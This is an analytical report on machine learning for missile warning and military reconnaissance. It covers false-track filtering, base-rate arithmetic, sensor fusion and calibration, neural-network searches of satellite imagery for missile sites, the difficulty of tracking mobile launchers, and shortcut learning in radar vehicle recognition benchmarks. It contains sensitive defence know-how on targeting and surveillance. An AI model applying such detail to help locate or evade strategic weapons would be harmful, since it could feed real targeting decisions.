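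The Space Development Agency's low-orbit network may grow to 300 to 500 satellites. The reason, according to congressional auditors quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*, is that existing satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track some new hypersonic weapons.

John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that more satellites and more sensitive sensors will also produce more false tracks. The company's answer is a program called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which takes candidate tracks from SBIRS, examines dozens of features such as speed and altitude, and scores the tracks as real or false. It therefore runs last, after the existing software. Public descriptions call it machine learning without specifying a neural network.

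Sodders reported a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks in which the software cut false tracks by 80% and discarded no real event. On the Space Force's figures, that would reduce false alarms from 1,200 per real event to 240, and potential events from about 6,500 a month to 1,300. Northrop Grumman's own page, *Ground Systems*, gives a lower figure of 70%, which would leave 360 false alarms per real event. Sodders did not report how many of the tracks were real. If the mix was the same as in the monthly figures, only about 83 of the 100,000 were real, and software that discards one launch in a hundred could easily have missed none of them.

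The accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software classifies as false. Sodders wrote that the aim was to reduce the number of false events operators see. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would show a doubtful track to the operator, who would make the decision. Nobody can correct a mistake if the software hides the track. Labeling the track instead lets an operator catch the error, but the operator then has to look at nearly as many tracks as before.

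It is unclear whether the software is in use. Its developers planned for the Space Force to accept it by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start of operations. There appears to have been no public announcement of either step, and Northrop Grumman's page still describes a "concept". The Space Force did announce other ground upgrades that year. Space Systems Command reported the acceptance of new mobile SBIRS ground stations in April, and Space Operations Command reported in September that a warning squadron had accepted new data-processing software called FORGE. Space Systems Command credited FORGE with faster detection and longer tracking but did not explain what part, if any, machine learning plays in it. The false-track software may have been delayed, cancelled or delivered without an announcement.

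In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose software that would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into a single picture of space and missile threats. According to Military Times, the software should issue alerts with confidence scores. An analyst might approve each alert, a person might supervise the process, or other machines might act on the alerts automatically. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. Such a system would give confidence scores a direct role in decisions, but the request is not evidence that one works.

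### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a system examines N objects and a share b of them are real launches. This share is the base rate. If the detection rate is d, the system correctly reports b·d·N launches. If the false alarm rate is f, it also reports (1 − b)·f·N objects that are not launches. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, is therefore

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Take d = 0.99 and f = 0.01, which are invented figures chosen to look good. If one object in a hundred is a launch, precision is

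0.01 × 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 50%.

If one object in a million is a launch, precision falls to about 0.01%. The system still detects 99% of launches and its false alarm rate is unchanged, but a million objects now include only one launch and produce about 10,000 false alarms. To reach 50% precision at this base rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

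The same formula applies to the Space Force's tracks. With 1,200 false alarms per real event, the base rate among candidate tracks is 1 in 1,201, or about 0.08%. A filter that keeps every real event and a fifth of the false ones has d = 1 and f = 0.2, which raises precision fivefold, to about 0.4%. This could save operators a lot of work, but 240 of every 241 remaining tracks would still be false.

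A base rate only makes sense for a specific question. Because countries test missiles regularly, the base rate of tracks that are missiles is much higher than that of tracks that are part of a nuclear attack. A system can therefore be very reliable at identifying missiles and still be almost useless as evidence of a nuclear attack.

### Why warning systems use a second sensor

A system could add a second sensor with the same rates and raise an alarm only if both report a launch. If their errors are independent, the joint detection rate is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the joint false alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With a base rate of one in a million, precision rises from 0.01% to about 1%, but the miss rate also doubles, from 1% to about 2%.

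The gain depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that sets off both sensors together. These add 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the joint false alarm rate. The other nine tenths still coincide only by chance, which adds 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, eleven times the rate with full independence, and precision drops to about 0.09%.

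| Sensors | Base rate | Launches detected | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| One | 1 in a million | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Two, independent errors | 1 in a million | 98% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Two, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1 in a million | 98% | 0.108% | 0.09% |

Adding a third sensor would help little if the same cause affected it too. Chance coincidences would almost disappear, but the shared false alarms would stay at 0.001.

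In Chan's test frames, some false alarms recurred at the same pixels. His network gave about 400 false alarms in the first pair of images. If the second pair gave a similar number, scattered at random over some 65,000 pixels, only two or three should have fallen on the same pixels as before, but 98 did. A second detection by the same sensor was therefore much weaker evidence of a launch than this simple calculation would suggest. Something must have stayed in place between the images, such as a feature of the ground or a flaw in the sensor. Chan mentioned scratches and dust on the filters, though he did not trace the false alarms to them.

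Dual phenomenology is meant to avoid this problem. An infrared satellite measures the heat of the exhaust, while a radar on the ground measures radio waves reflected off the missile's body and so still works after the motor has stopped. Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false detection by the satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo from an object climbing at several kilometres per second. Radar has its own false targets, such as satellites and meteors, but these do not look like rocket exhaust. Because the two kinds of sensor fail for different reasons, they should rarely both be wrong at the same time.

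The rule delays confirmation, since a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. Some problems can also still affect both sensors. They may send their data through the same computers, and computer problems have caused false US warnings, from a training tape in 1979 and a faulty chip in 1980. Operators can also link the two sensors' errors. If a satellite alarm leads them to lower the radar's threshold in that direction, the radar becomes more likely to pick up a false echo that seems to confirm the alarm.

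Agreement between sensors also doesn't show why someone fired a rocket. A satellite and a radar may both correctly detect a test or a space launch, and a government may still wrongly conclude that it is under attack.

Two neural networks that analyse the same infrared data do not meet the rule, even if different companies designed them. Both receive the same glint, and if the training images contained no such glints, training would not have taught either network to give it a low score. Chan, for example, left glare out of his images, so a second network trained on them would also have had no examples of it. Different designs and random starting weights remove some shared errors but cannot supply the missing examples.

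A network for satellite data and another for radar data are much less likely to make the same errors than two networks given the same data. They can still share errors if engineers trained both on launches from one simulator that models enemy missiles wrongly. The shared error is then more likely to be a missed launch than a false alarm. Both networks could give a low score to a real missile that flies differently from the simulated ones, and a rule that requires both to agree would make the system less likely to report it.

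The Defense Innovation Unit's request raises a related difficulty. Software that merges radar, infrared and intelligence reports into one score could use all the evidence more efficiently than a rule that two sensors must agree. But a score of 90% could come from two sensors independently detecting a missile or from one sensor producing a very strong signal. Operators would need to see each sensor's result separately to apply dual phenomenology.

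### When the confidence score is wrong

Engineers measure calibration, the match between a network's scores and how often it is right, by sorting test cases into groups with similar scores. In each group they compare the average score with the share of cases that were real. If 200 alerts have an average score of 0.9 and 120 of them are real, the true share is 0.6 and the network is overconfident by 0.3. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

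ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |share real in group m − average score in group m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in group m and N is the total.

Chan designed his network's output to imitate a probability. If it had been calibrated, at least 380 of the 401 pixels with scores of 95% or more would have contained missiles, but only one did. A gap this large is hard to attribute to chance, though a single frame is not enough to estimate the size of the error in general.

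The training data explain much of it. One in six of Chan's training patches contained a missile, compared with one in about 65,000 pixels in the test frame. Such a change in the base rate calls for a correction:

true odds = odds from the score × (odds in use / odds in training)

A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The odds of a missile were 1 to 5 in training and about 1 to 65,000 in use, so the corrected odds are 19 × 5/65,000, or about 0.0015. This is a probability of 0.15%, compared with the 0.25% observed. The network's scores may have been reasonable for the mixture it was trained on but far too high for a real image.

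An average over all pixels would have hidden this. The 401 pixels make up 0.6% of the frame, so if the scores for every other pixel had been perfect, the expected calibration error would have been about 0.006, which looks very good. For rare events, engineers therefore need to check calibration among the alarms themselves.

Overconfidence does the most damage when someone combines two sensors. With independent errors, each alarm multiplies the odds of a launch by d/f, which is 99 in the illustrative case. Starting from odds of one in a million, two alarms give

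0.000001 × 99 × 99 ≈ 0.0098,

or a probability of about 1%, as before. Now suppose that engineers trained both networks on equal numbers of launches and non-launches. An alarm from either would then carry a score of 99%. A person or program that took these scores at face value and multiplied the odds would get 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, and would conclude that a launch was 99.99% certain. The evidence is identical. The only difference is that the calculation has left out how rare launches are.

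A false alarm rate taken from an easy test can make the calculated probability too high, even if the base rate is right. If each sensor's false alarm rate is 5% in use instead of 1%, each alarm multiplies the odds by about 20 instead of 99. Two alarms then give a probability of about 0.04%, 25 times lower than the 1% calculated before.

Engineers can often correct overconfident scores by adjusting them to match outcomes on new data. For launch warning, false tracks are common enough to do part of this quickly, but data on real launches accumulates slowly, and a new sensor or missile may change how scores relate to outcomes. The requirements that Military Times quoted from the Defense Innovation Unit's call include limits on delay and better speed and accuracy than existing systems, but no test of whether alerts scored at 90% are right nine times out of ten.

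## Finding missile sites in satellite photographs

A missile launch site may stand for decades, so software can search for it in ordinary satellite photographs long before anyone fires a missile. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, by Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri (2017), describes one of the most fully documented public tests. The team compared people who used a neural network with people who worked unaided as they searched the coast of China opposite Taiwan for surface-to-air missile sites, which defend against aircraft and missiles.

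These sites are well suited to detection by software because most share a layout. Four to six launch pads, usually round, form a ring or half-ring around a command post. Roads connect the pads, earth banks often surround them, and ramps raise the radars above nearby obstacles. The pattern is typically 200 to 250 metres across, so it is clearly visible in an image with one-metre pixels, even when no missiles are there.

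### Training on 94 sites

The team took a public list of missile sites around the world and checked each one against satellite images. After leaving out 361 sites whose pads did not fit inside the network's field of view, they had 2,209 examples. For the Chinese search they used only the 94 in China but outside the search area, so the network could not memorise the sites it would have to find. For each of these sites they added four images of places 5 kilometres to the north, south, east and west. These 376 negative examples show similar land without a missile site, which makes it harder for a network to score well by learning the local landscape.

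The team's best network had 48 million weights, far too many to set from 94 examples alone. The team therefore started with weights that had already learned from 1.2 million everyday photographs, a method called transfer learning. Patterns such as edges and curves are useful in both kinds of picture. They also made altered copies of each example, in colour and in grey, in 33 positions, mirrored and unmirrored, and at 72 angles:

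2 × 33 × 2 × 72 = 9,504 versions

Copying images of the 94 sites at different positions and angles produced 893,376 positive images. A network can learn from these copies to ignore position and angle, but they contain no layouts beyond those of the original 94 sites.

To test the network, the team split the examples into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been used for testing. The network detected 96.7% of the sites and correctly rejected 99.7% of the negative examples. The paper reports the average of these two figures, 98.2%, as the network's accuracy.

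A similar network trained on the worldwide collection scored only 96.4%, although it had over 20 times as many examples. Marcum and colleagues suggest that a network for one country may work better than a general one. That is plausible, since Chinese sites resemble each other more than they resemble sites elsewhere, but the two networks were tested on different sets of sites. The gap in their detection rates also amounts to only two or three of the 94 Chinese sites. Testing both networks on the same sites would be fairer.

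### From 19.7 million chips to 2,079 candidates

The software cut the search area into overlapping square image chips, each 256 metres on a side and spaced 64 metres from the next. Most points on the ground therefore appear in 16 chips. A site that one chip cuts in half will usually lie near the centre of another, though that chip may still miss the site's edges. The search area covered 88,643 square kilometres and produced 19,691,304 chips. It excluded about 5,100 square kilometres of mostly rural land for which the team had only coarser images.

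The network gave each chip a score, and the team kept those that reached 99%. This left 9,278 chips, about one in 2,100.

Because the chips overlap, a real site should produce several detections close together. The software gave each detection i a density that depends on its neighbours:

density_i = Σ_j p_j · exp(−d_ij / D)

Here p_j is the score of detection j, d_ij is the distance between detections i and j, and D sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades. The sum covers detections within 150 metres. The software then repeatedly shifted each detection towards the weighted centre of its neighbours, and detections that ended up in the same place became one candidate. The candidate's score was the sum of its detections' densities. The top candidate in one part of the area scored about 160, whereas an isolated detection would score about 1.

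This step produced a ranked list of 2,079 candidates. Together they covered about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15% of the land the network had processed.

The software discarded any detection with no neighbours, including a real missile site. The network had given this site a score of 99.999%, but no adjacent chip passed the threshold. All three people who searched without the software found the site, but none of the six who used the software could, because the site was not on their list. John Cain's 1963 plan for the CIA's photo analysts carried the same risk.

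### Forty-two minutes against sixty hours

A web page showed the candidates one at a time, and a reviewer pressed a key to accept or reject each one. Four people who had never analysed satellite images did this after a one-hour briefing with about 15 example pictures. They finished in 42 minutes on average, or about 1.2 seconds per candidate. Three students with roughly 700 hours of experience searched the area unaided and took 60 hours on average. After adjusting for the land that the network had skipped, the team estimated that the assisted search was 81 times faster.

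The team measured quality with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate and precision in one number:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of real sites found, FP the number of false reports and FN the number of sites missed. The weakest novice found 11 of the 16 sites, missed 5 and made one false report, so the score was 22 / (22 + 1 + 5), or 79%. The novices averaged 89.9% and the unaided students 90.0%. Two more experienced reviewers who used the software both scored 96.8%.

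With so few people in each group, the nearly identical averages may be partly luck. Individual scores ranged from 79% to 94% among the novices and from 80% to 97% among the unaided students. The evidence for a large saving in labour is much stronger, because the slowest assisted reviewer took one hour and the fastest unaided student took more than 41 hours. The 42 minutes do not include the computer's time, which was about 23 hours for preparing the data and training the network and another 13 hours for scoring the area.

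Of the 16 sites, 14 came from the public list and two were discovered by the unaided students. A site that everyone overlooked would not count as a miss, so the true detection rates could be lower. One of the two discoveries has pads in a half-ring facing Taiwan, unlike any other Chinese site in the collection, and the network still detected it.

### Why most candidates were false

Only 15 of the 2,079 candidates (0.7%) were real, despite 98.2% accuracy in the test, because missile sites were much rarer in the search. One test image in five showed a site. In the search, only one chip in 77,000 did, even if all 16 overlapping chips around every site are counted as showing it. Precision falls sharply when targets are this rare, as it does in detecting missile launches.

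The test was also too small to predict how many false alarms the search would produce. Its false alarm rate of 0.3% corresponds to one mistake among 376 negative examples. At that rate, 19.7 million chips would yield about 59,000 false detections, over six times the actual number of detections. Part of the difference comes from the threshold, which was 50% for the published accuracy and 99% for the search, but 376 negatives are too few to measure a false alarm rate of one in 2,000.

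The paper also gives a false alarm rate of 1.6% at the 99% threshold. That is odd, because raising a threshold can only remove reported sites. The team may have counted a negative example as correct only when the network was 99% sure that it showed no site.

A search of all of China would have even lower precision because sites are sparser across the country as a whole. The study area had one site per 5,500 square kilometres, while the team's collection has about 110 sites for all of China, or one per 87,000 square kilometres. If false candidates were equally common everywhere, only about one candidate in 2,000 would be real. The method could still be worth using, because one person working at the novices' pace could review the national list of candidates in about 76 hours, while an unaided search at the students' pace would take about 6,000 hours.

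### Checking candidates for pads and launchers

Long lists of false candidates also tire reviewers. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), from the same university, tried to shorten the list by looking for the parts of a site. They searched the same area for the same 16 sites.

They first trained a newer network on 101 Chinese sites outside the area. It produced 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites. Separate networks then searched the land around each candidate, in images with half-metre pixels, for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. These vehicles, known as transporter erector launchers, carry, raise and fire missiles. A small final network used the number of each component within 150 metres to classify the candidate as a missile site or not. These counts could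 help rule out lookalikes such as a ring of round ponds, which might pass the first network but should contain no launchers.

| Method | Real sites kept | False candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcum and colleagues, site network | 15 of 16 | 2,064 | 0.7% |
| Cannaday and colleagues, site network | 16 of 16 | 338 | 4.5% |
| The same, with components, no site lost | 16 of 16 | 39 | 29% |
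| The same, with components, highest F1 | 15 of 16 | 11 | 58% |

Checking the components removed 88% of the errors without losing a site. In absolute numbers, most of the improvement on the 2017 search came earlier, from the new site network and from grouping detections over 300 metres instead of 150. Cannaday and colleagues also claim that the new network cut initial detections by a factor of 44, but they put the old total at 93,000, while Marcum and colleagues reported 9,278. The candidate counts do not depend on that figure.

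The results with components are probably too optimistic. The team tried more than 200 combinations of components, measurements and decision methods and scored them all on the same 16 sites. With so many attempts, some combinations will do well partly by chance. Losing one site lowers the detection rate by about six percentage points, so a method that kept all 16 here could easily miss a few elsewhere. Choosing one combination in advance and testing it on a new region would give a fairer estimate.

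People were still much better at the final decision. The best automatic list had an F1 score of 71%, compared with about 90% for novices working from the much longer list from 2017. Each novice accepted at most one of that list's 2,064 false candidates. At the same pace, they could review the shorter list's 55 candidates in about one minute instead of 42. Over a whole country, this would save days of work.

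### Why mobile launchers are harder

Many of the missiles that matter most to nuclear deterrence travel on trucks, because a mobile missile is harder to destroy in a first strike. Cannaday and colleagues tested their launcher network only on air-defence launchers at known sites, where it detected 99.7% of them with a false alarm rate of about 0.6%. In the search, the network examined only the land around candidate sites. These results therefore don't show how well it would find trucks carrying nuclear missiles, especially away from such sites.

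The network may also have learned to recognise the launch pad along with the vehicle. When the team added empty pads and missiles to the negative examples, the detection rate for launchers fell to 97.5%. According to the team, the new examples had forced the network to ignore the pad and rely on the smaller object. A launcher on a forest road has no pad, so neither rate is a good guide to how often the network would find one there.

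Searching open country would also produce many more false alarms. The launcher network used chips 32 metres across, and covering the study area would take about 87 million of them, even without overlap. A false alarm rate of 0.6% would produce over 500,000 false reports. If the rate fell to one in 2,100, the share of chips that the 2017 site network flagged, there would still be about 41,000. Analysts would have to repeat their review with each new search, because the launchers might have moved by the next day.

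Many civilian vehicles look like launchers from above. A launcher 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers only about 40 by 6 pixels in a half-metre image, and so does a large crane or lorry. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes excavators and ground graders as particularly hard to detect and classify, even though nobody is trying to hide them. *Information fusion for robust detection of scarce features/objects*, a doctoral thesis that continued the Missouri work, reports major improvements for engineering vehicles from using eight colour bands instead of three, and better detection of launchers from combining the outputs of several networks.

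Training examples are also scarce. Goupilleau, Ceillier and Corbineau (2021), in *Active learning for object detection in high-resolution satellite images*, point out that labelling military images often requires experts who spend most of their time on operations. Verenich, Velasquez and colleagues (2020), in *The Utility of Feature Reuse*, had only 100 launcher images for a project at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Transfer learning improved all six networks they tried, but the final test used only 20 images, so a single image changed the score by five percentage points. The images were apparently ordinary photographs, in which a launcher is much easier to recognise than in a satellite image. Cannaday and colleagues had 2,733 launcher examples, but these came from known missile sites, where launchers are easiest to find.

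Marcum and colleagues noted that one image often cannot show whether a fixed site is active, because crews routinely move launchers between sites or put them in nearby buildings. A mobile missile may spend most of its time under a roof or in a tunnel, where no photograph from above will show it and better recognition software cannot help.

When a launcher comes into the open, the time between images becomes critical. If it drives off at 40 kilometres per hour just after a satellite photographs it, 15 minutes later it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 5,000 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but the software still has to find the vehicle again and distinguish it from similar ones.

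Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) estimated that a future fleet of five satellites could deliver an image with one-metre resolution an average of about 45 minutes after it was ordered, and a fleet of 21 in under 7 minutes. The same launcher could travel 30 kilometres in 45 minutes and just under 5 kilometres in 7.

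Radar can also detect motion directly, because a moving object changes the frequency of the echo. But from orbit the ground appears to move at about 15,000 miles per hour, and the software has to pick out a truck going slightly faster or slower than that. The Congressional Budget Office found that satellites with the smaller of two antenna designs would need nearly ideal signal processing to detect vehicles slower than about 20 miles per hour. All the fleets of satellites it studied would have coverage gaps long enough to make tracking individual vehicles impractical.

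In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT thesis, MacDonald simulated larger satellite fleets that could track mobile launchers. These fleets needed 50 or more satellites and would cost a few hundred billion dollars, and cheap countermeasures could defeat them. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald argued that other scholars greatly underestimate the difficulty of tracking mobile missiles because they implicitly assume that crews will operate them badly. Satellites may become cheaper, but countermeasures could still defeat them.

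Others are much more confident. In June 2026 an opinion article in The Cipher Brief claimed that radar, optical satellites and AI together can provide "constant almost real-time global surveillance". Commercial fleets are growing. Vantor, a US satellite company, plans to be able to photograph any place on Earth every 15 minutes, according to Defense One's *‘Hybrid constellations’ are making it hard for militaries to hide* (2026). The fleet will not be complete until after 2029, and the satellites meant for frequent visits will take less detailed pictures. Searching for a launcher at an unknown location would also require photographing every place every 15 minutes, not just any chosen place.

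Frequent images are more useful when analysts already know where to look. Arms Control Wonk's *SinpoSatBot Post Mortem* argues that frequent passes by commercial satellites make it hard for North Korea to hide an entire ballistic missile test. A test involves people, vehicles and preparations at one place, so a satellite that misses one sign may photograph another. Satellites have far fewer chances to photograph a single launcher that leaves its shelter only briefly.

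## Recognising military vehicles, and why scores fall in new conditions

Software that finds a vehicle in open country still has to tell a launcher from a tank, a truck or a crane. Much of the public research on recognising vehicles by radar uses one collection, MSTAR, whose images date from the 1990s. Modern networks correctly identify the vehicle in about 99% of its test images. But networks can also identify most of the vehicles after researchers have erased them from the images, so the 99% score is weak evidence that a network would recognise the same vehicles elsewhere.

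### How a network reads a radar image

Researchers usually give the network a square image chip with one vehicle in it. Each pixel holds the strength of the echo from one patch of ground. Suppose a filter in the first layer has nine weights, 8 in the centre and −1 in each of the eight places around it. On even grass, where every pixel is 40, the filter gives 8 × 40 − 8 × 40 = 0. If a metal corner raises the centre pixel to 200, the filter gives 8 × 200 − 8 × 40 = 1,280. Many trained filters respond to bright points and edges in this way.

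Later layers combine these responses over wider areas. One unit might respond to two bright points a certain distance apart with a dark strip behind them. The calculation does not mark the boundary between vehicle and ground, so a pattern in the grass can raise the score for a vehicle type as easily as a pattern on the hull.

The bright points also move. A flat plate reflects a radar pulse away like a mirror unless it faces the radar, whereas a right-angled corner sends the pulse back over a wide range of directions. If a tank turns by a few degrees, some points vanish and others appear. The shadow depends on the depression angle, which measures how steeply the radar looks down from the horizontal. On flat ground a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow of length

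h / tan(depression angle).

For a vehicle 2.5 metres high, that is 9.3 metres at 15°, 4.3 metres at 30° and 1.4 metres at 60°.

A vehicle's radar image changes when its crew turns the turret or raises the gun. The ground adds its own echoes, and some pulses bounce between the ground and the vehicle before they return. Trees and buildings can hide part of the vehicle, or their echoes can overlap with its own. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, warn that such effects can make images of one vehicle type vary widely and different types harder to tell apart.

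### The MSTAR test

DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition, in the 1990s. Its ten standard vehicle types are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armoured carriers and scout vehicles (BMP-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 and BRDM-2), a self-propelled gun (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun vehicle (ZSU-23-4), a truck (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7). The radar recorded each vehicle from all sides at a resolution of about 30 centimetres.

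Under the "standard operating condition", researchers train a network on 3,671 chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on 3,203 chips taken at 15°. The images show only 14 individual vehicles (three BMP-2s, three T-72s and one of every other type), according to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of work on MSTAR. In the common version of the test, the same 14 vehicles appear in both the training and test images, so a network can score well on T-62s by learning the peculiarities of one particular T-62.

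In tests under "extended operating conditions", the test images differ from the training images in some way. Researchers test at 30° or 45°, use a different vehicle of the same type, add noise, blur the image or cover up to half of the target. Only three of the ten types have images at 30° and 45°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 versions of the extended tests, so a score "under extended conditions" means little unless the version is specified.

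Neural networks score very high on standard tests. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Fein-Ashley, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports scores between 90.3% and 99.1% for five networks of different designs. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) also reports 99.1%, for a recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt. Random guessing would score 10%. Shaya cites an experiment in which Geng and colleagues changed only the ground around the vehicles in the test images, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

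*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026) argues that MSTAR is good for building and debugging a classifier but poor for judging whether one is ready for use. Every chip has one vehicle near the centre and little clutter around it. Milligan's network scored 93% on seven MSTAR classes but only 41% on a newer dataset, ATRNet-STAR.

The second figure, 41%, is unreliable. The published results list ten military vehicle types from MSTAR, but ATRNet-STAR contains 40 civilian types. Milligan also attributes ATRNet-STAR to a US Air Force report of 2020, although Chinese researchers released it in 2025. A network trained on seven classes also could not have sorted vehicles into ten. The argument about MSTAR does not depend on this figure, because other researchers have measured the problem directly.

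### Recognising the vehicle from the grass

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but has nothing to do with the target. In MSTAR the shortcut is the ground. Schumacher and colleagues found in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter that the training and test images shared.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images. Shaya blacked out the same parts in the training and test images, and trained a new network for each version.

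| What remained visible | Belloni and colleagues | Shaya |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 98% | 99.1% |
| Background only | 23% | 73.3% |
| Vehicle only | 34% | 98.5% |

The results differ because the experiments measure different things. Shaya measured how much information about the vehicle type the background contains. A frame just 16 pixels wide around the edge of the chip was enough to pick the right type out of ten 73.3% of the time. Belloni and colleagues measured how much an ordinary network depended on each part of the image. Their network was right only a third of the time when given only the vehicle, although Shaya's 98.5% suggests that the vehicle and its immediate surroundings are almost sufficient. Some of that drop probably comes from the black areas, which were absent from the network's training images.

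Belloni and colleagues' network depended on the background much more for some vehicle types than for others. It recognised 99% of ZSU-23-4 images from the vehicle alone. For the BTR-70, it recognised 6% from the vehicle alone and 70% from the background alone. It also labelled 97% of ZIL-131 images correctly with the truck and its shadow removed, but Belloni and colleagues suggest this may mean only that it chose the ZIL-131 whenever it had little information.

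Part of this has an innocent explanation. Pulses that bounce off the vehicle and then the ground can appear in the image some distance from the vehicle, so the "background" may contain real information about the vehicle's shape. These echoes should matter less farther from the vehicle, but Shaya found that the score barely fell when the erased square grew from 64 to 96 pixels wide (74.9% against 73.3%), which suggests that the ground itself was responsible.

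Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, shared out the credit between vehicle, shadow and background with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Imagine revealing the three regions one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and noting how much the result improves when each region appears. A region's Shapley value is its average improvement. With V, S and B for vehicle, shadow and background, and v for the result when only the listed regions are visible, the background's value is

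φ(B) = ⅓[v(B) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(V,B) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(S,B) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(V,S,B) − v(V,S)]

Belloni and colleagues' accuracies can serve as an example. If a completely black image would give 10%, the level of chance, then

φ(B) = ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33) = 33 points.

The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. With the background's 33 points, these add up to the 88 points between 10% and 98%, so the background accounts for 37.5% of the credit.

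Li and colleagues tested eight networks, using each network's score for the correct type instead of its accuracy. The background's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and in four networks it was larger than the vehicle's. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also had the largest background share. Choosing a network by its accuracy on MSTAR could therefore mean choosing the one that depends most on the background.

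They traced part of the effect to brightness. Each vehicle type had its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to background brightness, which was much the same in training and test images. Differences in the height, density or moisture of the grass may have caused these differences in ratio. They changed the brightness of each background at random so that the ratio no longer indicated the vehicle type. This reduced the background's share, but the larger networks could still use the background's texture.

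Training on more radar images made the shortcut stronger. Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR images with the vehicles erased, six points more than ConvNeXt, which was first trained on ordinary photographs. The two scored the same on whole images. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts teaches a network a great deal about terrain, but has not tested this.

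### The network that learned the weather

Long before these measurements, lecturers warned students about shortcuts with a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. It works perfectly, even on photographs held back for testing, but fails completely on new ones. Someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, and realises that the network had only learned to recognise the weather.

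In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen looked for the story's origin and found no record that it happened. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was telling an almost complete version by 1991 and published it in 1992. Other versions differ on nearly every detail, including the decade, whose tanks they were and whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under cloud. In Marvin Minsky's version, the photographs with and without tanks differed in how the film had been developed.

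Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published a paper in 1964 on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, based on work they had done for the US Army at Philco-Ford. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. According to Branwen, neither the paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure.

The other is a recollection by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email he described a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which someone presented a network that detected tanks. Fredkin said at the meeting that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked this.

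Branwen proposes that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal and Randall's work and that his objection turned into a finding as people repeated it. This is plausible but unproven, since Fredkin did not name the speaker. If Branwen is right, the objection was probably mistaken, because Kanal and Randall's team processed their photographs with a Laplacian filter, which removes overall brightness. In its simplest form, the filter multiplies each pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours. Brightening the whole picture by an amount c therefore adds 4c and subtracts 4c, which leaves the result unchanged.

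Branwen also argues that modern networks are unlikely to fail like this, partly because engineers usually start from weights learned on ordinary photographs and train on shifted or altered copies. Modern networks may be unlikely to rely on overall brightness, but Shaya's network used both methods and could still identify most MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them. MSTAR is a better cautionary example than the tank story because anyone can download the images and repeat the test.

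### New ground and new angles

A shortcut does not lower test scores as long as the test images contain it. It fails under distribution shift, when the network is used on images that differ from its training images. Distribution shift can also cause errors in a network that has learned only from the vehicle, because the vehicle looks different from a new angle or under a tree.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *ATRNet-STAR* to measure such changes. They flew a drone-mounted radar over 40 types of car, bus, truck and special vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and sandstone, at depression angles from 15° to 60°. They report 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this figure counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. The dataset contains no military vehicles, so the scores measure how recognition responds to new conditions but not how well it would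 work on tanks.

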